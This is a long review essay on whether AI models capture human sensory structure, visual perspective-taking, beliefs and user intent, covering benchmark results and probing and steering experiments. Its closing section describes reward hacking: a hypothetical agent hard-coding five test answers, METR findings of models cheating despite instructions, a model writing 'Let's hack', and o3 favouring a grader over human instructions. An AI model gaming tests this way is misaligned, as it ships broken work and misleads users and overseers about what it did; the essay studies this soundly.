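Xie and Alanwar claim that text records how the entries of a shared codebook relate to one another, and that the senses supply the contents of those entries. Much of this evidence fits their view, since text-only models learn a large part of the structure of sensation. But different findings would count against each of the two claims.

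The first claim is that text contains the structure of human sensory judgments. Gaps between models and people would be evidence against it if they remained however researchers asked the question and however large the model was. Movement is the best candidate so far, because models that match human ratings well on the senses still match them poorly on movement. The evidence on colour and texture is less clear, because the comparison with photographs was unfair to the model. Low scores for listing properties are weaker evidence, since the same models can usually rate the features they fail to mention.

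The second claim, that text leaves out the content, depends on what "content" means. Suppose a woman's colour sensations were all systematically swapped, so that tomatoes gave her the sensation other people get from limes, but every relation among the colours stayed the same. She would rate every pair of colours as everyone else does. If "content" means whatever differs between her and other people, comparing ratings could not detect it in a person or a model, and none of these studies provides evidence about whether a model has it.

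Content could also mean whatever lets someone recognise orange on seeing it. Researchers could test the claim in this sense by connecting a text-only model to a camera without telling it which signals go with which words. They would then see whether the model could match them from the pattern of similarities alone. If it could, the structure in text would be enough to supply the content. If it first needed some matched words and pictures, the number it needed would roughly measure how much its text had left out.

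Even a model that captured the full structure of human sensory judgments could be wrong about an individual. The Lancaster Norms describe the average experience of thousands of people, but a colour-blind person may find a red cushion and a green one almost identical. To predict what that person will notice in a particular room, a model would have to adjust the average pattern to them and work out what they can see from where they are sitting.

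## Whether models can tell what a person can see

A card with a digit on it lies flat on a table. A man on one side reads the digit as 6, and a woman opposite him reads it as 9. If someone puts a cereal box between her and the card, she can't see the digit, but he still sees a 6.

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else sees. Level 1 is knowing which objects another person can see, so the man knows whether the box blocks the woman's view. Level 2 is knowing how those objects look from her position, which includes knowing that she reads a 9 and that the cup on his left is on her right.

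A person can answer a Level 1 question by imagining a straight line from the woman's eyes to the card and checking whether anything blocks it. Level 2 questions take more work. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which adults took longer to answer them the further another person's viewpoint was turned from their own, while the angle did not affect their response time on Level 1 questions.

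Children also master Level 2 later. In Jean Piaget's Three Mountain Task, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that shows what a doll sees from another side. According to *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024), four-year-olds typically pick the photograph of their own view, which psychologists call an egocentric error. Children can generally pick the doll's view reliably by age seven or eight.

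### Accuracy by angle

Models that take images make egocentric errors too. Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024) tested 12 of them in *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, and all did significantly worse when a question required taking someone else's perspective. Skill at detecting objects was a poor predictor of skill at perspective-taking. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a later study of 43 models that found a strong egocentric bias. People got 91% right in that study.

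Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, measured how the accuracy of four OpenAI models changes with the angle between the model's view and a person's. They showed the models pictures of a room from above, with a person standing near a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. An arrow showed which way the person was looking. The Level 1 question was whether the person could see the symbol, and the Level 2 question was what symbol the person saw. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each angle, where 0° means the model and the person share a view and 180° means their views are opposite.

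| Level | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 78 |
| 1 | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| 1 | o3 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| 2 | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| 2 | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| 2 | o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |

GPT-4o-mini's Level 2 scores are what we would expect if it simply reported the symbol as it appears in the picture. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the person's view was nearly the same as the picture's or nearly opposite to it. Prunty and colleagues think these models relied on a shortcut, such as turning every 6 into a 9 when the person faces the other way. This shortcut doesn't help when the person is standing to one side. People get slower as the angle grows, but adults in earlier research remained highly accurate. Prunty and colleagues did not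 test people.

Some of the errors have nothing to do with perspective. The models often couldn't tell which way the person was facing, even with the arrow. When asked for the colour of the wall in front of the person, o3 was right 72% of the time, or 80% excluding cases where the person faced a corner. GPT-4o's score of 31% at small angles is also odd, because the person's view there is close to the model's own and an egocentric model would do well. GPT-4o also identified 91% of upright symbols in a control test. It may have flipped symbols it should have left alone, perhaps because its instructions included a warning that a 6 can look like a 9.

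### Rotation or the other person

A wrong answer at Level 2 can mean that the model doesn't realise the other person sees something different, or that it realises this but can't work out what they see. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. Their pictures show a card with characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The model picks which of four options the monkey sees. For "81", the options are the correct answer "18", the camera's view "81", and two distractors.

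The 103 publicly available models scored 9% on average, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the camera's view 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues then gave 24 of the models two more questions about the same pictures. One tested whether the model knew that the monkey's view differed from its own, and the other whether it could rotate the characters, with no mention of anyone's perspective. These 24 models averaged 90% on knowing that the views differ, 26% on rotation and 10% on what the monkey sees.

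Most of these models knew that the monkey saw something different but were close to guessing when they had to rotate the characters. That spatial weakness is enough to explain why they couldn't find the right answer, but not why they scored so far below 25%. Someone who knows that the monkey sees something else, but not what, should at least rule out "81".

The better models provide clearer evidence that rotation isn't the only problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and got 50.5% of the rotations right. If it had used both abilities together, it should have got about 50.5% of the monkey questions right (the product of the two scores), but it got 33.9%. Of the 24 models, 22 scored below the product of their two scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining the two abilities. A simpler possibility is that the model is told to rotate in the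 rotation questions but has to work out that rotation is needed in the monkey questions.

The task also has a flaw. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would see blank paper, or mirror writing if the card were transparent. But the researchers scored answers as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera, so that the characters would look upside down to the monkey. They marked one model wrong for answering that "q" would look like "p" from the other side, which is correct for mirror writing. Only 8% of all answers fell into the category that includes this one, so the flaw can't explain the main result, though it may have lowered some models' scores by a few points.

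Newer models still do poorly at rotation when no other person is involved. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), scores for imagining a 90° rotation ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. A low Level 2 score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands other people unless researchers also test rotation separately. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) goes further by asking seven questions about each scene, starting with which objects are in it and ending with how it looks to someone else, so that researchers can find the first step at which a model fails.

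### The director's hidden block

Level 1 needs no rotation, so it gives a cleaner test of whether a model uses what it knows about another person's view. In the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues used with people in 2000, a participant moves objects at the request of a director who sits opposite and can't see all of them. If the director asks for the small candle, the participant should ignore any candle that the director can't see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which adults reached for the wrong object 24% of the time and children of about six 52% of the time.

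Zhang and colleagues gave nine models a version with coloured blocks, in which a partition hid one block from the director. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71% of the time. But when the director asked for a block, they chose the right one only 12% of the time and the hidden one 78% of the time. Seven models got none of the twelve scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got them all right. When the correct block was the largest or smallest in the model's own view, all seven retested models got at least 11 of 12 right, so they understood the words and the answer format.

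This looks like a failure to use knowledge of the other person's view. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, offer another explanation. People can refer to things they can't see. A woman who asks for "the largest suitcase" may mean one she put behind the sofa. The procedure in the human experiments makes clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game. Guo and colleagues' basic prompt explained when the director could see a block, but not what the director knew or which blocks the request referred to.

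In 160 test scenes, a director said "move the largest block", but the largest block was hidden from the director. When asked only which block they would move, five of six recent GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When first asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. They mostly answered this first question correctly, then moved the block that the director couldn't see.

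Guo and colleagues think the extra question about what the director could see changed how the models interpreted "the largest block". Once a prompt separates what the director sees from what "you" will move, a model may take the request to be about its own view. Several results support this. Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of which ones the director could see, changed the GPT models' choices by at most about 5 points. The visibility question also made little difference when the researchers asked three GPT models which block the director meant, rather than which one they would move. When the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies listed the visible blocks correctly but moved the wrong block.

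Not every model showed this effect. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the extra question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, asking first what the director could see raised correct moves from 12% to 59%. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is hard to say why the effects were opposite. Either result shows that a question meant to measure perspective-taking can change it.

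An ambiguous request doesn't explain every failure. Prunty and colleagues told their models that the director had never seen the shelves before and didn't know where anything was, which rules out the suitcase reading. In one set of trials, o3's accuracy still fell from about 97% to 37% when an object hidden from the director also fitted the description. Results were similar when a text grid that labelled the blocked cells replaced the picture, so difficulty reading the image isn't the main explanation either. On these trials, o3 seems to have had trouble setting aside what only it could see, though it is a much older model than GPT-6 Astra.

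### From seeing to knowing

What someone has seen also determines much of what they know. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided the false-belief task into two steps. In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar where some boots are in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry. A model must first work out who perceived each event, then use that to work out where Lucas will look for the boots. To test the second step alone, the researchers gave the models a correct list of who had perceived what.

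They also tried removing everything Lucas hadn't perceived before asking where he would look. These are the scores of four of the models on stories with false beliefs.

| Model | Who perceived what | Belief, given the full list | Belief, given only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 72% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 61% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 38% | 99% |
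| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 32% | 98% |

The first column counts individual sentences and the others count whole questions, so the drop from the first to the second partly reflects stricter scoring. The difference between the last two columns is more informative, because the models had the right information about Lucas in both cases but did much worse when the text also mentioned the pantry. Jung and colleagues attribute this to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. The near-perfect scores in the last column don't show that the models understood Lucas's belief, because when the text doesn't mention the pantry, a model only has to say where the boots are.

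*PICTURE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has the model state explicitly what a character doesn't know. Guo and colleagues' most effective prompt similarly stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block.

More recent models still have trouble when the question doesn't mention knowledge. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions about short stories for *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park. The dog stops beside an injured person, out of Mark's sight, and doesn't come back when he calls. The question asks whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for the dog, because he doesn't know that anyone is hurt.

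Claude Opus 4.5 got 69% of these questions right, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and GPT-5.4 61%, where guessing would give 50%. People got 92%, although only two people took the test and each answered 50 questions. More reasoning produced no clear improvement. In a second test, models had to spot stories in which a character acts on something that character couldn't know. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68% of the stories correctly, compared with 76% for people.

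Telling the models to pay attention to what each character knew raised their scores on the first test by about 15 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. So some of the errors came from overlooking what Mark knew rather than from being unable to work it out. Training on fiction may encourage this, because writers rarely mention an injured stranger unless someone is about to find them, and a model trained on stories may predict where the plot is going instead of what Mark would do.

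### Pictures that fool people

A model that correctly identifies where a person is and what is in front of them can still be wrong about how those things look to them. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs are the same size, but most people see the one surrounded by large circles as smaller than the one surrounded by small circles. To understand how the picture looks to people, a model has to recognize both that the discs are the same size and that they look different.

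A model could say both things without examining the picture, because many books and websites describe the illusion. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) therefore tested models on pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no trick, such as circles that look different in size and really are. Many models still treated them as illusions. They had apparently recognised the type of picture and repeated what people usually say about it.

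In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the illusions by degrees and also made control pictures without the feature that causes the illusion. In the disc example, the control would omit the surrounding circles. A model that still misjudges the discs has trouble seeing the difference. If it judges them correctly without the circles but gives the textbook answer with them, recall is the more likely cause. Sun and colleagues found that models often kept the same answer after a change that was obvious to people. They attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding the picture, Qwen models' errors to limits in visual processing, and Claude Opus 4.1's errors to competition between perception and memory.

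Passing these tests would show that a model can judge what is in a picture, which a person could also do by measuring it with a ruler. To test whether the model knows how the picture looks to people, researchers could ask it how much larger one disc must be before most people see the two as equal, then compare its answer with measurements from people. They would need new arrangements of circles so that the model couldn't recall a published result.

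*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) compared four early models with people and found that the models mostly didn't report illusions as people do. If a model did report that one of two equal discs looks larger, it might have misjudged their sizes as people do, or it might have judged them equal and predicted that people wouldn't. Asking it both which disc is larger and which will look larger to most people would show which explanation is right.

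## Evidence from inside models

A model's answers don't show how it computed them, so researchers also examine its hidden states. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose developers publish the parameters, so most of the evidence comes from open models that are well behind the newest commercial systems.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A hypothetical model has a hidden state of only two numbers. It reads stories about the living room and predicts whether the host will go to the window or the radiator.

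| Story | Can she see the window? | First number | Second number | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 | Window |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 2 | Window |
| 3 | No | −2 | −1 | Radiator |
| 4 | No | −3 | −2 | Radiator |

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(she can see the window) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

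Here h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the hidden state. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b until the probabilities fit the researchers' labels for the stories. One probe that sorts all four stories correctly has w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, so it uses only the first number. It gives a probability of 0.88 for story 1 and 0.12 for story 3.

Now suppose the rest of the model ignores the first number and forecasts "window" whenever the second is positive. The probe is still accurate, but the number it reads has no effect on the forecast. Steering can reveal this. With a direction v and a strength α, the hidden state h becomes

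h′ = h + αv

In story 3, adding 4 to the first number changes (−2, −1) to (2, −1). The probe now gives 0.88, but the forecast is still "radiator". Adding 2 to the second number instead changes the original pair to (−2, 1) and the forecast to "window".

Steering experiments can mislead too. A large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt a model, so researchers compare the effect of the chosen push with that of equally large pushes in random directions. Steering can also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. To check for that, researchers can remove the direction from the model's activations during an ordinary run and see whether the model loses the ability.

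*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives two more reasons not to take a probe's accuracy at face value. First, a complicated probe can learn the task itself, and probes can score well even on networks with random parameters. Second, a hidden state can't contain more information about a story than the story's text does. So a successful probe shows at most that the model has put the information into a form that is easy to extract.

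### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then replaces with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a small open model. One kind predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would think it was.

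Many of the model's attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism, carried information about what was true. Most carried no information about what Noor believed, but the probes predicted this with more than 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers.

Steering only along the direction for Noor's belief hardly changed the model's answers, much as with the first number in the toy model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what was true may have outweighed this change. They then steered along a direction for cases where the character believes a false statement. This raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on questions where the character was right from 95% to 85%.

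A model that ignored whether Noor saw the swap would answer both versions the same way, so it would never get both right. The most informative figure is therefore the share of stories in which the model gets both right. Steering raised this share from 31% to 58% in Mistral, while steering in a random direction gave 32%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering raised it only from 37% to 38%. Steering apparently made Mistral more responsive to what characters had seen, but in DeepSeek it mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

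Language models may represent beliefs better when they are larger or instruction-tuned. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this finding to *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, by Bortoletto and colleagues.

### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can find information about a belief without showing how the model produced it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to work out the whole procedure, mainly in Llama-3-70B. Here is a story like theirs:

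Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in four steps:

1. It tags the people, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Bob is the first person and Carla the second, and likewise for the bottle and cup and for the beer and coffee.
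2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup, next to the tag "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the end of the text. Attention then finds the place in the story with matching tags and retrieves "second drink".
4. The model uses the tag "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and gives that as its answer.

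The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. Storing tags makes sense for a model that reads a story before it reads the question.

To test this account, the researchers swapped hidden states between stories. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the second story and put it in the same position in the first. Doing this after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the hidden state contained the word itself. But when they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

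"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, but the account predicts it. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied state carries the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that only associated Carla with certain drinks would be unlikely to produce this answer.

If Carla can observe Bob in the story, she also knows what is in the bottle. The model seems to handle this with a third lookback, in which it gives the sentence about who can see whom its own tag and later uses that tag to fetch information about Bob. In one experiment, the original story said that Carla could not see Bob, so the right answer was "unknown". Replacing that sentence's hidden states with those of a sentence saying that she could see him changed the answer, but only in layers 10 to 23. Swapping the hidden states of the question and answer worked only after layer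 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone, but both together did. This would make sense if the two places held matching tags, because changing only one would break the match.

The researchers used only stories that the model already answered correctly, 80 in each experiment, so the results don't explain its mistakes. Because each story had only two characters, they also couldn't tell exactly what the third lookback fetches. Nobody in a story like Bob and Carla's has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, which is easier to track. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the collection Noor's story comes from, which does include false beliefs.

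### When a belief conflicts with the facts

In the closest follow-up so far, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. They varied the order of the sentences, so a model couldn't consistently answer correctly by repeating the last colour.

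The researchers looked for a small part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer when copied from one text to another. They found one that controls the answer about what colour Anna believes the cup is. But copying this part also changed the answer about the cup's real colour, almost as strongly. The part, which Steele and colleagues call a slot, holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

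A different part of the hidden state, at the end of the question, selects between belief and fact. The researchers call it a router. They copied in a router from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never the colour from the other text. So the router carries an instruction like "answer with the belief", not a particular colour.

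A probe alone could have misled the researchers about where the selection happens. In one of the models, a probe at the colour word could be used to determine with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but the slot at that word does not make the selection.

They also removed the router from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, the share of correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than steering alone that the model normally uses the router.

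These results partly support the lookback account. When a belief depended on what a character had seen, changing the description of what she saw changed one model's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what she saw made no difference. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model needs a lookback to work out a belief but not to repeat one that the text states. Their study is not a full replication because they did not rerun the layer-by-layer swaps.

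They also cite a challenge to the method from Sutter and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible search can find a part of the hidden state that behaves as a hypothesis predicts, even if the model doesn't work that way. Steele and colleagues restricted their search to linear directions for this reason, and the removal test also helps address the problem. But their models only had to name a colour or a material. It is still unknown whether the same router affects predictions of what Anna will do.

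### What a sender wants

Communicative intent is harder to locate than a belief about a cup, because people often don't state it. In the preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher working alone, looks for intent in messages from people sharing something they have made. Some senders want recognition and others want evaluation. Both kinds of message end with the same words, such as a statement that the birdhouse works now, but they begin differently. One sender says they are proud of what they made, while another says they would rather hear about the flaws before publishing.

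Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model's reply. The probe learned from seven pairs of phrasings and then classified an eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words got 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe also reached 100% in five other models, and the six models came from four families. It did almost as well on versions of two of the models without instruction tuning, so the models had probably learned the distinction from predicting text.

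The identical endings are a limited safeguard, because attention carries information about earlier words into later hidden states. Testing on new phrasings is the stronger control. But someone who writes "I'd rather hear the flaws" has stated what they want, so a model could pass that test by understanding the sentence without inferring anything about the sender.

Kwon therefore also tested messages that only imply the intent. Someone who says the object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants recognition, and someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants evaluation. The probe classified 87% to 95% of these messages correctly, compared with 65% for counting words. Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe could have been detecting warmth rather than intent. To check this, another test trained the probe on warm messages and applied it to neutral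 ones, where guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, so in Llama it may have relied partly on warmth.

The models didn't always act on what the probe detected. The table shows how often they replied without offering feedback when people wanted recognition.

| Model | By default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
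| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often failed to act on the intent, and steering largely fixed this. The other three already did fairly well, so steering had little to improve. A program scored the replies by searching for phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, checked 60 replies, and the program's scores matched their majority verdict on 88% of them.

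The information also appeared before it could easily change the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there raised the score only from 65% to 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 99% accurate at layer 10, but steering did not clearly help until layer 14. Kwon acknowledges that the same delay may occur with information that models do act on, but did not test this.

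Steering at the strength that produced these improvements could also override an explicit request. Among people who had asked for criticism, the share who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply suppress feedback, because it is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. That is some evidence for Kwon's interpretation, but the effect in the Qwen models looks a lot like suppression.

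The comparison with random directions was also close. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages, first towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards evaluation. The learned direction produced a difference of 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. None of 48 random directions matched this, but the best reached 13 and 15. In Llama, a random direction tied with the learned one on short replies, though the learned one did better on longer ones.

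Several other tests failed or were inconclusive:

- The difference between the average hidden states for the two intents did not work as a steering direction.
- Switching off attention heads one at a time did not fix the problem, so no single head seems to be responsible.
- A test planned in advance to explain why some models act on the intent and others don't was inconclusive.
- Steering Qwen2.5-3B worked less well on long replies. The model acknowledged the sender first and then often drifted back into feedback.
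- Probes could also tell whether someone with a problem wanted support or help, with 71% to 86% accuracy against 57% for counting words. But steering along that direction changed the replies no more than random directions did.

With an explicit instruction, the score was 93%, about the same as with steering. A vague instruction to consider what the person is looking for lowered the score from 65% to 45%.

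Almost all the causal evidence therefore concerns one contrast, between wanting recognition and wanting evaluation. In an appendix, steering on a second contrast, between venting and wanting a solution, raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 70% to 98%, but there is no comparison with random directions. For four of the six models in the table, Kwon also used the same messages to choose which layer to steer and to measure the improvement. For the other two, Kwon chose the layer using one set of objects and tested it on another, and the effect held up. Nobody else seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

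### A model's picture of its user

Models may also represent who is writing to them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the user in a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Probes then identified these attributes in new conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

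The researchers also edited the user model. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards one kind of user and then the opposite kind, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which kind of user. It was right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the attribute.

In one disturbing case, an edit changed the model's factual claims, not just its tone or recommendations. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

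The best directions for steering differed from the best directions for reading. Chen and colleagues steered best with probes trained at the end of the user's last message, though these were slightly less accurate at identifying attributes. Kwon also had to look for a steering direction separately. So even when a model uses the information a probe has found, the probe's direction may not be the best one for changing that information.

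Later work covers more attributes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) examines 13 in three open models and uses steering along random directions as a baseline. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a user model from hidden states. They report that this works better than asking the language model directly, and that the extracted user model predicts how behaviour changes after an edit.

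### Meaning or wording

These directions may only track the words people use. Garg tested this objection on the conversations from the dashboard study with a classifier that used only short sequences from the text and no language model. It identified the users' attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the probes did. That isn't surprising, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out a user model. The steering results are separate evidence that this objection doesn't address.

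Garg proposes measuring how much of the available room for improvement a probe uses:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probes for implied recognition or evaluation close 63% to 86% of the gap between the score from Kwon's word counts and a perfect score of 100%. The probes for support or help close 33% to 67%. The word counts serve as a baseline for what simple features of the text can achieve. The percentages are rough, since a better text classifier would raise that baseline.

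A stricter control changes the wording between training and testing. Garg applied it to an earlier study of whether models represent the truth of a statement. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on statements about Spanish translations, while the model's probes were 97% accurate. On the user attributes, the text classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when the training and test conversations came from different language models. If the dashboard probes stayed well above that range on the same split, they would be better evidence of a user model.

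Wording is less likely to explain some of the other results. Kwon's probe worked on phrasings it was not trained on. One of Steele and colleagues' routers still worked when "reckons" or "is convinced" replaced "believes". In the lookback experiment, the question's wording was the same in both stories, so the answer "beer" depended on the order of the drinks.

Other controls would help settle the matter for intent. Kwon compared the probe with word counts, but not with a sentence-embedding model, a simpler system that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If such a system could separate birthday presents from portfolios equally well, the probe might be detecting the topic rather than an inference about the sender. Researchers could also use the same message with opposite intents, such as "It's cold in here" said as a complaint by a shivering visitor and as a boast by the owner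 of a wine cellar. The probe would then have to work in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kwon's probe classified 23 more natural messages perfectly, but Kwon wrote them all, so further tests should use messages whose senders say what they wanted.

For user models, the most useful missing test is probably to remove the direction for socioeconomic status. Researchers could do this in real conversations where richer and poorer users ask the same question, and see whether the answers become more alike. If they do, the model had been using its estimate of the user's status. Otherwise, either the model doesn't ordinarily use that estimate or the same information also reaches the answer by another route.

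## Whether deployed systems act on the intent they infer

Kwon's small models often detected that someone wanted recognition and offered criticism anyway. Companies now use much larger models as agents that write software and operate computers for hours with little supervision, so a model that understands what a user wants but doesn't act on it can do more harm. But when an agent does something its user didn't want, it may instead have misread the request, or the request may have been unclear.

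### Three causes of unwanted behaviour

Suppose a programmer maintains the software that calculates delivery charges for an online shop. Automated tests check the charges for five sample parcels. The tests are failing, and she asks an AI system for help.

- **Misreading.** She writes, "We put our prices up yesterday and now the delivery tests fail. Can you fix them?" The software has the new prices and the tests still expect the old ones, so she wants new tests. The system changes the software back to the old prices.
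- **An unclear request.** She writes only, "The delivery tests are failing. Can you fix them?" Nothing in the code shows whether the software or the tests are wrong. The system guesses, and guesses wrong.
- **Acting against a represented intent.** She writes that the software is charging the wrong amounts and asks for a correct calculation. The system notes that she wants the right charge for every parcel, but it can't find the error. It adds five lines that return the expected amounts for the five sample parcels. The tests pass, and the next customer pays the wrong amount.

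If the request was unclear, clearer instructions would prevent the mistake. Asking the system to restate the request before it starts would expose a misreading. If the system restates a clear request correctly and still writes the five lines, it has probably acted against an intent it represented. This could happen without a secret goal, because the information may have come too late to affect the output, as it sometimes seemed to in Kwon's models, or the aim of passing the tests may have outweighed it.

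The five lines are an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, because training that rewards passing tests rewards the five lines as much as a real fix.

### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. In one experiment, METR varied the instructions for a task and measured how often the model cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

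| Instruction | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Keep to the methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the later instructions came close to stopping the model from cheating, which suggests it wasn't cheating only because nobody had told it not to. The smaller differences between prompts may not be meaningful. Rogero's copy of the table doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, but every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. 80% and 95% would then be 16 and 19 runs, and chance could easily explain that difference.

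A model might also try to follow an instruction not to cheat but fail to recognize that its shortcut counts as cheating. When METR asked models about such shortcuts, they acknowledged that this wasn't what the user wanted. METR concluded that the models understood users' intentions and acted against them. The models' answers are reasonable evidence that they could recognize the shortcuts as unwanted, but don't show that they considered this while working. Similarly, a student may see that an essay copies its source as soon as a teacher asks about it, without having thought about it while writing.

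Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence on this point. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that worked out, during training, how to satisfy a test without doing the work and then wrote "Let's hack." But in a study by Thaman, which Rogero also cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Those models may have misjudged what the user would accept or been making excuses.

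An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to separating the causes. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it on cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Because the researchers had told o3 what people wanted, a lack of that information is unlikely to explain the result.

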